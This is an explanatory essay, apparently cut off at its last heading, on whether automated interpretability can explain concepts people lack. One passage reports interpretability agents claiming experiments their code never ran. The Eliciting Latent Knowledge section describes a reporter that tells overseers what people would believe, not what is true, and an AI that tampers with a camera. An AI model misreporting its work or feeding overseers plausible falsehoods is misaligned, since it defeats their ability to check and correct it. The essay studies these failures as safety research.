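# Interpreting superhuman concepts: can automated interpretability explain what people have no concept for?

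## How AI explains AI, and what a concept beyond human knowledge would be

Interpretability is the study of how the inner workings of a trained neural network produce its behaviour. Engineers choose the network's architecture, data and training procedure, but training sets its billions of numbers, which no one can understand simply by reading them. Researchers study those numbers and the calculations that use them to learn why a model answered as it did, or how it would behave in a situation nobody has tested.

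For years, people explained the components of AI models by hand, one at a time. Large models have far too many components for that, so researchers now give much of the work to other AI systems, which propose, test and score explanations. This approach is called automated interpretability. The explanations nearly always use words that people already have, which works well as long as the model under study uses roughly the same concepts as people. A more capable model might rely on distinctions that no person has drawn. An explanation in existing words could then leave out the part that matters, perhaps without any sign that something is missing.

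### Reading and changing a network's internal states

A language model takes in text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and passes them through a stack of layers. At each layer, it computes an activation for each token, which is a long list of numbers. Each position in that list is roughly a neuron.

Researchers first tried to work out what individual neurons respond to, and in image models they sometimes succeeded. *The Urgency of Interpretability*, a history of the field by Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, describes a neuron that responds to cars and draws on other neurons that respond to wheels. In language models, most neurons seemed to respond to many unrelated words and ideas. The usual explanation is superposition, in which the network has more concepts to store than neurons, so it stores each concept as a direction instead. A direction is a fixed mixture of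 many neurons, say a lot of neuron 12, a little of neuron 700 and a negative amount of neuron 3. A space with thousands of dimensions has room for an enormous number of nearly perpendicular directions, so the concepts interfere with one another only slightly. *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field by Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), still classes superposition as a hypothesis, since neurons can respond to unrelated things without it.

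A feature is a direction of this sort, or a more complicated pattern in the activations, that tracks some property of the input or the task. The simplest way to measure a feature's strength on a token is to multiply each entry of the activation by the matching entry of the direction and add up the results. Directions work for many properties but not all. Barez and colleagues cite work in which networks store a property along a curved surface or spread it over several interacting parts.

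If a researcher already has a property in mind, the standard tool is a probe, a simple classifier that learns to detect that property from a network's activations. To build a probe for past tense, the researcher collects sentences with and without it, records the activations, and trains the classifier to tell the two groups apart. A good probe shows that the information is present, but not that the network uses it. It also can only find what the researcher thought to look for.

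A sparse autoencoder needs no such list of properties. It is a second network that learns to rewrite each activation *h* as a sum of a few directions from a large dictionary:

h ≈ b + z₁d₁ + z₂d₂ + … + zₘdₘ

Here each *d* is a direction, each *z* is its strength (zero or positive), and *b* is a constant. Training penalises the squared distance between the activation and its reconstruction. It also penalises the sum of the strengths, which pushes most of them to zero. *DECODE* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2026) puts typical dictionaries at 16,384 to 262,144 features, with fewer than one in a hundred active on any given input. One feature in its examples responds to "integral", "derivative" and "algebra", and another responds to "freind", "adress" and "recieve". Nobody programmed the autoencoder to look for mathematics or spelling mistakes, and it gives each feature only a numbered direction,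 without a name.

To find out whether a network uses a feature, researchers intervene on the feature. They can add its direction to the activation while the model runs, replacing *h* with *h* + *αd*, where *α* sets how much is added. Anthropic did something close to this when it amplified a feature for the Golden Gate Bridge in one of its models. Amodei recalls that the model then brought up the bridge in unrelated conversations. Researchers can also remove the direction, by subtracting the part of the activation that lies along it, and see how the output changes. Both methods give stronger evidence than a probe, but neither is conclusive. Barez and colleagues give the example of a direction that steers a model towards or away from refusing requests. The direction clearly matters, but the model may also represent refusal in places that nobody has found.

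### The labelling loop

An autoencoder produces roughly a hundred thousand unnamed directions. The procedure for naming them comes from OpenAI's 2023 paper *Language models can explain neurons in language models*, which applied it to all 307,200 neurons of the older model GPT-2. Later researchers applied it to autoencoder features. The model under study is called the subject, and the model that writes the explanation is called the explainer.

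1. Run the subject over a large body of text, record the feature's strength on every token, and keep the passages where it is strongest.
2. Show some of these passages to the explainer, with the strengths marked, and ask for a short label that covers what they have in common.
3. Give the label and some new passages to a second model, the simulator, without the strengths, and ask it to predict the strength on each token.
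4. Compare the predictions with the real strengths. The score is usually the correlation between them.

*On the Limits of Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) describes a version in which strengths run from 0 to 10, the explainer sees five of the twenty strongest passages, and the simulator works on five other strong passages and five random ones.

An invented example shows the arithmetic. Suppose a feature activates most strongly on passages containing the words "loan", "mortgage" and "debt", and the explainer labels it "words about money". A better explainer might label it "words for money owed". The table shows how strongly the feature activates on nine test words and what a simulator might predict from each label.

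| Test word | Real strength | Prediction from "words about money" | Prediction from "words for money owed" |
|---|---|---|---|
| loan | 9 | 8 | 9 |
| mortgage | 8 | 7 | 9 |
| debt | 7 | 9 | 9 |
| river | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Tuesday | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| green | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| salary | 0 | 9 | 0 |
| profit | 0 | 7 | 0 |
| coin | 0 | 8 | 0 |

With *a* for the real strengths, *p* for the predictions and a bar for an average, the correlation is

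r = Σ(a − ā)(p − p̄) / √(Σ(a − ā)² × Σ(p − p̄)²)

which is 1 for a perfect match and about 0 for no relation. Take the first six words only. For "words about money" the top of the fraction is 95 and the bottom is 98, so the label scores 0.97. Now keep the three borrowing words but replace river, Tuesday and green with salary, profit and coin. The same label for the same feature scores −0.05, because the simulator predicts high strengths on words where the feature is silent. "Words for money owed" scores 0.99 on both sets.

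Researchers also use variants of the last two steps in which a model judges either whether a whole passage should activate the feature or whether the highlighted tokens in a passage fit the label, instead of predicting strengths.

### Where human concepts enter

The most obvious place is the label, because an explainer learned its vocabulary from human text and its instructions ask for a short phrase that a person will understand. This preference for human terms is deliberate. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *Automated interp Research Agenda* (2026) takes a family doctor as its example user and asks for the model's internal workings to be explained in medical terms. Orgad, Barez and colleagues (2026), in *Interpretability Can Be Actionable*, call the translation of internal signals into meaningful concepts "a critical bottleneck". The same preference appears in the field's definitions.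 Barez and colleagues allow that a concept may have no natural human description, but a page later they use the word "feature" for representations of human-interpretable concepts. They also note that researchers have done little to characterise concepts that people can't interpret.

The contrast examples also depend on human concepts, though less obviously. In the invented case, the result depended on somebody thinking of "salary" as a near miss. Random text seldom contains good near misses because most of it is unrelated to the feature. *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models* (2024) notes that the passages that activate a feature make up less than 0.01 per cent of those that matter. A person, or an AI system that learned from people, can invent near misses for borrowing. It is hard to see how anyone would know what counts as a near miss for a distinction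 that nobody has drawn.

The choice of examples can also affect the score more than anything else does. Van der Ben, Roch and colleagues (2026) found in *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow* that pipeline choices, above all which texts and passages researchers happened to sample, changed scores more than the autoencoder's design did. Chen (2026) found in *Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them* that on one widely used collection, a rule that ignored the label and only checked whether the middle token was marked outperformed the AI scorers.

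Researchers then have to interpret the score. Suppose the borrowing feature responds to borrowing words only in some sentences, based on a distinction people have no word for. Its strengths are 9, 7, 0 and 0 on four borrowing words, and 0 on each of four random words. Given the label "words for money owed", the simulator predicts 9 for each borrowing word and 0 for the rest, which gives a score of 0.57. A researcher who sees that score will probably conclude that the label needs work or that the feature is noisy. Another possibility is that people lack the concept, but the score gives no sign of this.

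It isn't clear that human review helps here. Kim and colleagues built a system in which experts sort features into five categories, four of them kinds of failure. One is "noisy activation", for features whose examples show no coherent pattern. Experts would presumably put a feature that tracked a distinction people have no concept for in this category, since they have to see the pattern as coherent. Because no true label exists to check against, the system also treats agreement among several explainers as a sign of reliability. Kim and colleagues acknowledge that explainers may share biases, and a common human vocabulary is a large one. OpenAI's 2023 list of limitations already included neurons that stand for single concepts people "don't understand or have words for".

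### What AI agents do in interpretability in late 2026

The loop above is a fixed routine that uses language models for two of its steps. Newer systems are agents, which are language models that choose a tool, look at the result and decide what to do next. Barez and colleagues describe agents that can use probes, autoencoders, and methods for tracing which components cause an output or for editing a model. If a model may have a hidden gender bias, such an agent could train a probe for gender, turn the probe into a direction, add that direction to the model's activations, and check whether its answers change, without a person choosing the layer or the tokens.

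*Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents* (2026) tested an agent of this kind on six analyses that human researchers had already published. The agent designed and ran its own experiments. Its explanations appeared to agree with the experts', but closer examination found problems with using such agreement to evaluate an agent.

*SAEScientist-Bench* (Tan, He and colleagues, 2026) provides a more controlled measure. An agent receives the name of a concept, such as Portuguese or tax filing, and must find the feature that best represents it among 131,072 in a dictionary for one of Google's open models. It writes its own test texts, including near misses (an English text about Portuguese, for instance), measures the candidates and submits one. The benchmark then checks how prominent the feature is when the concept is present, how well it separates the concept from near misses, and how far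 adding it pushes the model's writing towards the concept, which is called steering. The best of ten agents scored 65.8 overall, against 85.6 for features that experts had chosen. The best agent came close to the experts on separating the concept from near misses, with 92.9 against 98.9, but the best steering score was 31.5 against 57.8. The agents also often misread their own measurements.

These are real research skills, but every task in the benchmark involves finding a feature for a given human word, and an AI judge grades the steering by how much the output expresses that word. Success at these tasks is therefore only weak evidence of an ability to find important features that people have no word for.

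AI agents' reliability is also uneven. The talk *Automating Mechanistic Interpretability* describes agents that claimed to have removed components and measured the effect, though their code showed they had not. Barez and colleagues cite a study in which tools for reading activations gave agents no clear advantage over just observing the subject model's behavior.

Two other lines of work rely less on a fixed set of labels. Some researchers train models, such as natural language autoencoders, to turn a whole activation into free text. Others replace the human reader with a language model. In *Agentic-imodels*, Singh, Tan and colleagues (2026) had agents evolve statistical models for tables of data, and counted a model as interpretable if a language model could read its printed form and answer questions about its behaviour. Unlike the labelling loop, this approach distinguishes between an explanation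 that lets some reader predict a system and one that a person can follow.

### Three ways a concept can be out of reach

A concept here is a distinction that an agent represents and can use to solve tasks. In *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap*, a study of the chess program AlphaZero, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2023) treat human and machine knowledge as two overlapping sets. A superhuman concept is one in the machine's set but not in the human one. Superhuman performance doesn't prove that such concepts exist, because a machine may win by sheer calculation with ideas that every player has. Schut and colleagues set that possibility aside, but even without it, an unexplained feature could be any of three different things.

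It could be a familiar concept that the network represents in an unfamiliar way. For example, the network might represent Portuguese, or borrowing, as a mixture of hundreds of neurons, or along a curve that no standard autoencoder would pick out. People already have the concept and lack only the knowledge of how the network represents it. Once somebody finds the feature, anyone who knows what Portuguese is can confirm the match.

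A concept beyond human knowledge could be a new one that people can learn. Nobody has drawn the distinction yet, but a person with the right examples or teacher could come to use it. In *We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary*, Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim (2025) borrow the psychologist Lev Vygotsky's idea that there are things a learner can do only with help. Which things these are depends on the learner. A club player may be unable to learn a chess concept that a world champion picks up from a few positions. Hewitt and colleagues also distinguish naming a concept from understanding it. Researchers can identify a direction in a model, name it and use it to steer the model without knowing what it means.

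Or it could be a concept no person could grasp. The distinction might depend on ten thousand weak cues at once and have no shorter description. Given enough years, a person could do the calculation on paper and still be unable to apply the distinction to a new case. This possibility is much harder to establish than the other two, because a failed lesson may only show that the teaching was bad, whereas one successful lesson shows that a concept is learnable. An example is Move 37, which the Go program AlphaGo played in the second game of its 2016 match against Lee Sedol. Hewitt and colleagues suspect a general concept behind the move and wrote in 2025 that people had yet to understand it, which leaves open whether people could learn it.

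Methods that scale with computing power need results that a machine can check. The forum post *Prospects for Alignment Automation* is fairly hopeful about automating interpretability, and its argument depends on that condition. An unfamiliar code meets the condition because agents can try more dictionaries and more tests, and people can already recognise the target and write examples of it. More computing power should therefore help a good deal, and the obstacles are mostly cost and engineering.

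If a concept is new but learnable, a machine might search for it, but the current labelling loop will return the nearest familiar phrase. Somebody still has to learn the concept, which takes human time unless AI systems can speed up the teaching too. If no person could grasp the concept, an AI system might still predict the feature and steer with it. Whether that would count as an explanation, or whether the word "explanation" needs a new account, is disputed. The practical importance of these differences depends on how common each case is in real models and whether anyone can tell them apart, since the labelling loop could give all three kinds of feature the same score of 0.57.

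## Arguments that more capable models will use concepts people lack

Labelling scores can't settle whether more capable models will use concepts people lack, so researchers have argued on more general grounds that they will, or at least could. Only one of the four main arguments, a curve from 2019, is a forecast of what happens as models improve.

### A curve that falls, rises and falls again

The curve is Chris Olah's sketch of how interpretable he expected models to be at each level of strength, and it doesn't plot measurements. Olah led an interpretability team at OpenAI at the time. Evan Hubinger (evhub, 2019) summarized Olah's thinking in *Chris Olah's views on AGI safety* after long discussions with him, and Olah replied that the summary was accurate. (AGI is artificial general intelligence, roughly an AI system that can do most of what people can.)

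Olah's curve of interpretability against model capability starts high because the simplest models are easy to understand. A linear regression multiplies each input by a fixed number and adds up the results, so a model of house prices might add 2,000 dollars per square metre. The curve then drops because somewhat larger models need concepts that they lack the capacity to represent fully. Olah's theory is that they use confused approximations instead. With more capacity, models replace these with crisp concepts that people recognise, and the curve rises. Around human-level performance it falls again, as models move to concepts that are still crisp but "now quite alien".

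*Chris Olah's views on AGI safety* supports the climb with one comparison, that the image classifier InceptionV1 is easier to interpret than the weaker AlexNet, and gives no example of the final drop. Daniel Filan, who reviewed evhub's post about a year later, doubted even the evidence for the climb. Better classifiers seem to have concepts closer to human ones, but nobody knew how the networks built those concepts. When researchers searched widely for the image that most strongly activates a given neuron, they got bizarre, unrecognizable pictures. Filan also pointed out that a network can use easy concepts that are hard to recover. People easily understand their own concepts, for example, but neuroscientists still can't identify most of them from the brain's wiring.

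Even if the final drop is real, it may only mean that understanding takes more effort. A commenter asked where AlphaGo Zero, a Go program far stronger than any person, would sit on the curve. Olah guessed that it must have abstractions Go players lack, and hoped that people could understand them with effort. He expected the downward slope to consist of ideas that are extremely useful to anyone who internalises them but "take more and more effort to understand". Hubinger was more optimistic, and thought the drop came from assuming that people would read the models without help. If AI systems helped them, interpretability might level off or keep rising. That would require either that the AI systems can teach people what they find, or that we count the systems' own understanding as good enough.

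A deeper objection is that the curve puts concepts on a single line, from confused through human to alien, when concepts can differ in many ways at once. A concept of "bird" that left out ostriches and included the platypus would still support most of the same predictions. A model might go from worse than human to better than human through concepts like that one without ever coming close to ours, and then there would be no peak. Image classifiers give mixed evidence. They make some mistakes that a child might make, such as taking a dark, shiny stone for a sea lion, but they also change their answers after edits too faint for anyone to see. The usual reply to this objection is the natural abstraction hypothesis, which holds that the world itself favours certain concepts.

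It seems more plausible that each subject has its own curve. The essay *Will AGI Learn Alien Concepts?* discusses three kinds of concept. It argues that the final drop is unlikely for perceptual concepts such as "dog", because there may be no better way to predict what counts as a dog than by the features people already use. Theoretical concepts have changed more. Physicists have replaced most of the ancient Greeks' concepts of matter and motion, while the concept of a dog has barely changed, and an AI system working on physics could replace more concepts. People invent the third kind for a purpose, like "pawn", which nobody would need without chess. An AI system in a field that nobody has thought about yet would have to invent its own.

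On this view, a model could be well past the peak for mathematics and close to it for furniture. The essay expects the drop mainly because better concepts are useful. It acknowledges that they can also take more work to use, which is why nobody calculates the path of a cannonball with quantum mechanics, but a good advanced concept can also turn a hard problem into a familiar one. The essay compares the difficulty of understanding such concepts to that of a modern physicist explaining electronics to people in the year 500. People did eventually learn electronics, so the comparison is much better support for the claim that models will use new but learnable concepts than for the claim that they will use concepts nobody could grasp.

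### Why human labels can't select an honest translator

In *Eliciting latent knowledge*, Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021) ask how to train a model to report what it already represents. Their example is the SmartVault, a building that protects a diamond with machinery too complicated for the owner to operate, so an AI system operates it.

The core of the system is a predictor that takes in camera footage and a proposed sequence of actions, and outputs what the camera will show afterwards. A search procedure tries many sequences and carries out one whose predicted footage looks good to people. But footage can appear to show a safe diamond even if somebody has swapped the diamond for a fake or put a screen in front of the lens. To predict such footage correctly, the predictor must represent the tampering somewhere in its calculations.

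To let the owner ask about it, the designers add a reporter, a second output that uses the predictor's internal calculations to answer questions such as "Is the diamond still in the room?" They train it on simple situations where people are sure of the answer, and hope that it will also answer honestly in complicated ones.

To see what could go wrong, Christiano and colleagues suppose that the predictor and the owner each reason with a Bayes net. This is a set of variables joined by arrows, with probabilities that say how each variable depends on those pointing to it. The predictor might have a variable for what is at each point (x, y, z) in space. The owner has a single variable for where the diamond is, with values such as "in the vault", "in a robber's pack" and "out of the country". Training could then produce either of two reporters:

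- The direct translator converts the predictor's variables into the owner's. It goes through the points in space, finds the diamond and reports which of the owner's values that location matches.
- The human simulator looks only at the actions and the footage, including the predicted footage, and works out what a person who saw them would believe.

Here is how each would answer the question about the diamond.

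| What happens | True answer | A person's label | Direct translator | Human simulator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The door locks and nobody enters | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| A thief carries the diamond out in full view | no | no | no | no |
| A thief tapes a crooked photograph over the lens and takes the diamond | no | no | no | no |
| A thief leaves a perfect fake | no | yes | no | yes |

Training picks a reporter *r* with a low total loss on the labelled examples,

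L(r) = ℓ(r(x₁), y₁) + ℓ(r(x₂), y₂) + … + ℓ(r(xₙ), yₙ)

where each *x* is a situation, *y* is the person's label and *ℓ* is a penalty for disagreeing with it. On the first three rows, both reporters match every label, so their losses are equal whatever penalty the designers choose. A million more examples of that kind wouldn't separate them. Adding the fourth row with its human label makes matters worse, because it penalises the direct translator for being right.

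The information the owner wants here, that the diamond is gone, is ordinary. Christiano and colleagues deliberately consider only questions that people already understand, and set aside the problem of explaining new concepts. Under their version of the problem, if people thought that miasma caused flu, the AI system wouldn't have to teach those people about viruses. The basic argument is therefore about familiar concepts that a network represents in an unfamiliar way. It matters because training on human labels can fail even for these concepts.

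The labelling loop checks labels against activations, not human opinion, but it has a related weakness. Suppose a feature tracks whether the diamond is really in the room. If people understand what is happening in every test passage, the labels "the diamond is there" and "an observer would think the diamond is there" predict the same activation strengths and get the same score.

Christiano and colleagues first try to improve the labels by letting the person who planned the tampering do the labelling. Say the camera has a hundred software flaws that a person could think of. The planner exploits flaw 9, and an observer who checks only flaws 12, 17 and 90 misses it. The planner's labels rule out a reporter that copies the observer, but not one that checks all hundred flaws, which would still reason entirely in human concepts.

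The next improvement is to have AI assistants expand what people know. Christiano and colleagues reply that "gradient descent is more efficient than science". Gradient descent, the procedure that adjusts a network's numbers to fit its data, may reach useful knowledge with much less computing power than any process whose steps people can follow. They think a more powerful successor to AlphaFold, the system that predicts the shapes of proteins, could well take less computing power to train than a model that explains why a protein folds as it does. If so, the SmartVault's AI could tamper with the camera using a fact about transistors that even the assisted humans haven't learned yet.

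People might be able to learn that fact, but teaching it to them takes more resources than the machine used to learn it. This matters a great deal for any plan to solve interpretability with more computing power. In the worst case, the best model for predicting footage has no variable corresponding to "diamond", and people who adopted that model would no longer know how to label anything except the footage. Christiano and colleagues worry most about messy mismatches with no short description, which come closest to concepts that nobody could grasp. They don't expect a neat mismatch, in which a machine's model uses atoms where people's uses solid objects.

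Penalising complexity might be another way to make training favour the direct translator, but for a large enough predictor the penalty favours the human simulator. The simulator has to contain a whole model of a person and the translator needs only a dictionary, but the dictionary grows with the predictor and the model of a person doesn't. Alignment Research Center's *ELK prize results*, from a contest for solutions, describes a proposal to reward reporters whose answers depend more on the predictor's internal state. But a dishonest reporter could earn this reward by using that state as a source of random numbers to choose among stories that fit the footage.

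All of this is worst-case reasoning, in which one plausible failure is enough to reject a method. Christiano and colleagues say it isn't obvious which reporter gradient descent would find. Christiano put the chance that a worst-case solution exists at perhaps 50 per cent.

There is some reason to expect language models in particular to be simulators. The forum post *[ASoT] Some thoughts on human abstractions* uses the concept "tree" as an example. To predict what people write, a model benefits from learning the test people use to decide whether something is a tree, including the cases in which a good fake fools them. It gains much less from learning what really is a tree. However, *Evaluation-Conditioned Training* (2026) cites work that used no labels to find directions in activations that track truth, which suggests that the knowledge can often be read from the model. Its approach is to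 train a model under evaluators of varying quality, so that the model can extrapolate to an ideal evaluator at deployment.

### Counting the possible distinctions

In *Xeno-Interpretability*, Pierucci, Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues (2026) approach the question by considering how many distinctions a network could draw. They call an internal distinction a "xeno-representation" if a model uses it and humans have no adequate concept for it.

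A property, in this sense, is any set of a network's possible internal states. It holds in those states and fails in the rest. A network with just ten states has 2¹⁰ = 1,024 properties, because each state is either in the set or out of it. One of these properties always holds and one never does. The other 1,022 form pairs of opposites, so there are 511 ways to divide the ten states into two groups. With 300 states, the number of properties is about 2 × 10⁹⁰, far more than the number of atoms in the observable universe.

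The idealised version treats activations as exact real numbers, so the number of states is infinite. Every human description, whether in English, mathematics or code, is a finite string of symbols. One could therefore arrange all descriptions in a single numbered list, with the shortest first and alphabetical order within each length. Let P₁, P₂, P₃ and so on be the properties that they describe, and choose a different state s₁, s₂, s₃ and so on for each. Now define a new property:

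D = the set of every sₙ that is not in Pₙ

D holds in state s₁ exactly when P₁ fails there, so D differs from P₁. For the same reason, D differs from P₂ at s₂, and from every other property on the list. So no finite description on the list picks out D. This is a version of Georg Cantor's nineteenth-century proof that some infinite sets are larger than others.

Real computers store numbers with limited precision, so a real network has a finite number of states, and one could describe any property by listing whether it holds in each state. But most properties have no description much shorter than that list. For a network with 1,000 states, the list has 1,000 yes-or-no entries. Fewer than one property in a thousand has a description more than ten entries shorter, because there are far fewer short descriptions than properties.

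Pierucci and colleagues acknowledge that almost all of these properties are useless. An arbitrary set of states needn't correspond to anything the network tracks. They count an internal structure as a representation only if it varies reliably with some regularity and contributes reproducibly to the network's computation. They say it is an empirical question whether trained models have representations outside human concepts.

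The argument is weaker than that concession suggests. Even an oven dial with ten settings has 1,024 properties, if every set of settings counts as a property, so the count has nothing to do with capability and can't show that better models will use stranger concepts. No real model could use a property that has no finite description, because its program and stored numbers are a finite description of how to compute every distinction it makes, though that description might run to billions of numbers. The argument leaves open the possibility that some distinctions have a shortest description too long for anyone to take in, and so that some concepts are beyond any person's grasp, but it gives no reason to think that training produces them.

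Pierucci and colleagues suggest some reasons elsewhere in the paper. They expect language models' concepts to overlap heavily with human ones, since the models learn mostly from human text, but see no reason why every useful intermediate step should match a human concept. They imagine a feature that responds to a deceptive promise, a deceptive cadence in music, an exception that changes the meaning of a legal rule, and a late branch that changes a program's result. "Broken expectation" roughly covers these cases, but the feature might follow a more exact pattern, which a person could probably learn from examples. Pierucci and colleagues hope people will eventually understand some xeno-representations, so their term covers both concepts people could learn and concepts they couldn't.

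Another argument comes from AI agents that train together. In earlier experiments, agents developed codes that worked almost perfectly for the task but that people could barely interpret. The reward depended on whether another agent could use the message, and nothing pushed the code towards human concepts. This is a better argument than the counting argument because it identifies a training pressure that could produce unfamiliar concepts. But a code that people can't read may still express concepts they already have.

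### What the search methods can find

Researchers keep finding familiar concepts in models, such as sentiment, refusal and the Golden Gate Bridge, which is odd if models are full of unfamiliar ones. Pierucci and colleagues compare this to the physicist Enrico Fermi's puzzle about why nobody has seen any sign of aliens in such a large universe. Their answer is that most methods, like probes, look for human concepts. Network Dissection, a method for image models, compares parts of the network with a fixed list of visual concepts, such as objects, textures and colours. Persona vectors, which are directions for character traits, start from a description of the trait in words. Sparse autoencoders need no list or description of concepts, but researchers commonly judge their results by whether they can give the features coherent labels.

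Finding human concepts in a model doesn't show how many of its other features match human concepts. In a hypothetical example, models A and B each have 1,000 features, of which 950 match human concepts in A but only 500 do in B. Researchers train probes for 100 common human concepts and find 90 of them in each model. Since the result is equally likely for either model, it can't help researchers tell which kind they have. A more informative test would pick features without regard to their meaning and count how many can't be explained. Those features would need further study, since they would include noise and familiar concepts in unfamiliar forms.

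This argument seems sound to the extent that the methods are selective. It weakens one reason to think unfamiliar concepts are rare, but gives no reason to think they're common. It also applies both to concepts people could learn and to ones they couldn't, because a search for known concepts would miss either kind.

Some evidence avoids the problem. If researchers could replace a model's activations with features they can name and the model still performed nearly as well, unnamed features would contribute little to its performance on those tasks. Researchers can also find structure before anyone has a name for it. Pierucci and colleagues cite TweetyBERT, a network that learned the notes, syllables and phrases of canary song from unlabeled recordings.

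### Can a concept be beyond translation?

Some philosophers doubt that a completely alien set of concepts makes sense. Davidson (1974), in *On the Very Idea of a Conceptual Scheme*, ties having a conceptual scheme to having a language, and holds that two groups have different schemes only if nobody can translate between their languages. But if we couldn't translate any of the sounds some creatures made, we would have little reason to call those sounds a language. To treat them as speech, we have to credit the creatures with detailed beliefs and intentions, and it's hard to see how we could do that without translating some of what they say.

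Davidson argues that a defender of alien schemes can't describe the creatures' sentences as largely true but untranslatable, because we don't understand truth in a language independently of translation. Following the logician Alfred Tarski, he explains truth through statements such as "'Schnee ist weiß' is true if and only if snow is white", whose second half translates the German.

This is a strong objection to the idea of a wholly alien mind, but claims about AI are usually more modest. Davidson allows that "we can be clear about breakdowns in translation when they are local enough", because what we can translate helps us make sense of what we can't. A language model that writes good English but also uses a few unfamiliar concepts would be such a case. Researchers can also change a feature and measure what happens, which is a kind of evidence Davidson didn't consider. This lets Pierucci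 and colleagues separate identifying a representation from interpreting it.

Davidson's discussion of partial failure causes more difficulty. A friend points at a ketch, a kind of two-masted sailing boat, and calls it a yawl, which is a slightly different kind. The friend may have mistaken the boat or may use the word differently. Davidson argues that when others think differently from us, no general principle forces us to say that their concepts differ and not just their beliefs. Suppose a model treats the platypus as a bird. It may have a different concept of a bird, or our concept and a false belief about the platypus. Anyone counting the unfamiliar concepts in a model will have to make many decisions like this, and the total may depend on how they make them.

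Davidson also considers getting help from a translator. Perhaps we can translate Saturnian, and Saturnians can translate Plutonian, although we can't translate Plutonian ourselves. He asks how we would know that the Saturnian was translating at all. People who rely on one AI system to explain another are in much the same position. The explaining system could be like the human simulator, whose reports would be fluent and pass every check people could make, but would describe only what people would have believed anyway.

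In *The View from Nowhere* (1986), the philosopher Thomas Nagel defends the idea that parts of reality may lie beyond anything people could conceive. According to T. R. Edward, Nagel rejects as a form of idealism the view that even superior beings could conceive only what human minds can. Nagel points out that people with the permanent mental age of a nine-year-old can't conceive of some things that we can, and suggests that we might be limited in the same way compared with other beings. A review of the book in The New York Review of Books uses the example of a dog, which can't understand calculus. These comparisons make it reasonable to accept that some concepts are beyond us, but they can't show that any AI system has one. People, unlike dogs, can also use writing and computers to extend what they understand.

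Nagel counted Davidson as an idealist of this kind, but their positions may be compatible. *Thomas Nagel's view that Davidson is an idealist* points out that a child may be unable to grasp a truth expressible in the child's own language. Adults might be in the same position with some truths expressible in English. This possibility fits neural networks well, because their numbers and arithmetic are already in human notation. If a network draws a distinction using ten thousand weak cues, a printout of every cue and its weight would be a complete translation, even if nobody who read it could grasp the concept.

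## Arguments that models and people will arrive at the same concepts

The alignment researcher John Wentworth proposed the best-developed argument for shared concepts, the natural abstraction hypothesis. An abstraction here is a summary of a system that drops most of the detail and keeps what an observer needs to make predictions. *Abstractions are not Natural*, an essay arguing against the hypothesis, describes natural abstractions as those that a wide variety of minds should converge on.

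The hypothesis combines three claims: the world can be summarised well, different learners find the same summaries, and ordinary human concepts are among them. Some of these claims could be true without the others. For example, there might be thousands of equally good summaries of the world, in which case people and machines would rarely settle on the same ones.

In *The Plan* (2025), Wentworth and his collaborator David Lorell use a box of gas to show how the world could favour one summary. Each collision between molecules multiplies any uncertainty about their velocities. Even a superintelligence would start with some uncertainty about a real gas, so it would soon lose track of individual molecules. It could still use the total energy, the number of molecules and the volume, which stay fixed. The way gases behave makes those three numbers the best summary for any observer, however it thinks.

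Further evidence comes from babies, who learn new words from a handful of examples, as Wentworth and Lorell (2025) point out in *Natural Latents*. There are 2¹⁰⁰⁰ ways to sort 1,000 objects into those a word covers and those it doesn't. Each yes-or-no example can be relied on to rule out at most half the candidates, so five examples are enough only if the baby has already narrowed them to about 32. This is a good answer to the argument that a network could draw astronomically many distinctions, since learners evidently ignore nearly all of them. But babies share a brain design, so their agreement about what words mean is weaker evidence about machines. Wentworth and Lorell also cite signs that neural networks converge with one another and with people, though some of that convergence may come from training on the same human-made text and pictures.

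Lawrence Chan, Leon Lang and Erik Jenner, who reviewed Wentworth's work in 2023, split the hypothesis into narrower claims. One of the two that matter a lot here is that natural abstractions are clearly separate. A learner could track a gear's rotation speed and its temperature, or only the product of the two, with each raised to some power. Changing the powers slightly would give a slightly different concept. If learners used such mixtures, there would be a continuous range of concepts and little reason to expect two learners to match.

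The other claim is that a general learner can pick up any natural abstraction when the need arises. Someone who has never seen snow has no concept of it, but learns the concept quickly after a snowfall. If this holds generally, most superhuman concepts should be new to people but learnable. The exceptions would be abstractions too large for a human brain to hold. The DNA sequence that trees of one species share is a good candidate, because you can read nearly all of it from any one tree and it accounts for most of what the trees' genomes have in common.

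### The two conditions for a natural latent

Wentworth and Lorell have made part of the hypothesis precise. A latent variable, or latent, is something an agent doesn't observe directly but uses to explain what it does observe. Let X₁ and X₂ be two parts of a system. A latent Λ is natural if it meets two conditions:

- **Mediation.** Given Λ, the parts are independent, so learning about one reveals nothing more about the other: P(X₁, X₂ | Λ) = P(X₁ | Λ) × P(X₂ | Λ).
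- **Redundancy.** Either part is enough to work out Λ, so Λ = f₁(X₁) = f₂(X₂) for some functions f₁ and f₂.

The temperature of a gas nearly meets both conditions. Any chunk of the gas large enough to measure gives the same temperature, and once you know the temperature, you learn almost nothing more about one chunk by measuring a distant one.

Few real variables meet the conditions exactly, so Wentworth and Lorell measure the errors in bits, where one bit is the uncertainty in a fair coin flip. The mediation error is the information the parts still share once the latent is known, I(X₁; X₂ | Λ). The redundancy error is the uncertainty about the latent that remains after seeing one part, H(Λ | X₁) or H(Λ | X₂).

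Their worked example is a coin whose bias, the chance of heads, is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1. Carol flips it 1,000 times, then another 1,000 times. The two batches are independent given the bias, so the bias mediates between them with no error. Each batch also gives a good estimate of the bias. For a bias of *p*, the standard error is √(p(1 − p)/1000), or about 0.016 for a nearly fair coin. One batch might give 0.62 and the other 0.605.

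Those estimates are close but not equal, so the exact bias fails the strict redundancy condition. Wentworth and Lorell therefore switch to a coarser variable, the median of a batch, which shows whether heads or tails came up more often. The two batches nearly always have the same median. Their medians are likely to differ only if the bias is within about 0.03 of one half, which covers about 6 per cent of the possible biases. Averaged over all biases, someone who has seen only the second batch has 0.058 bits of uncertainty about the median of the first.

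### Why one agent's concept would be recoverable from another's

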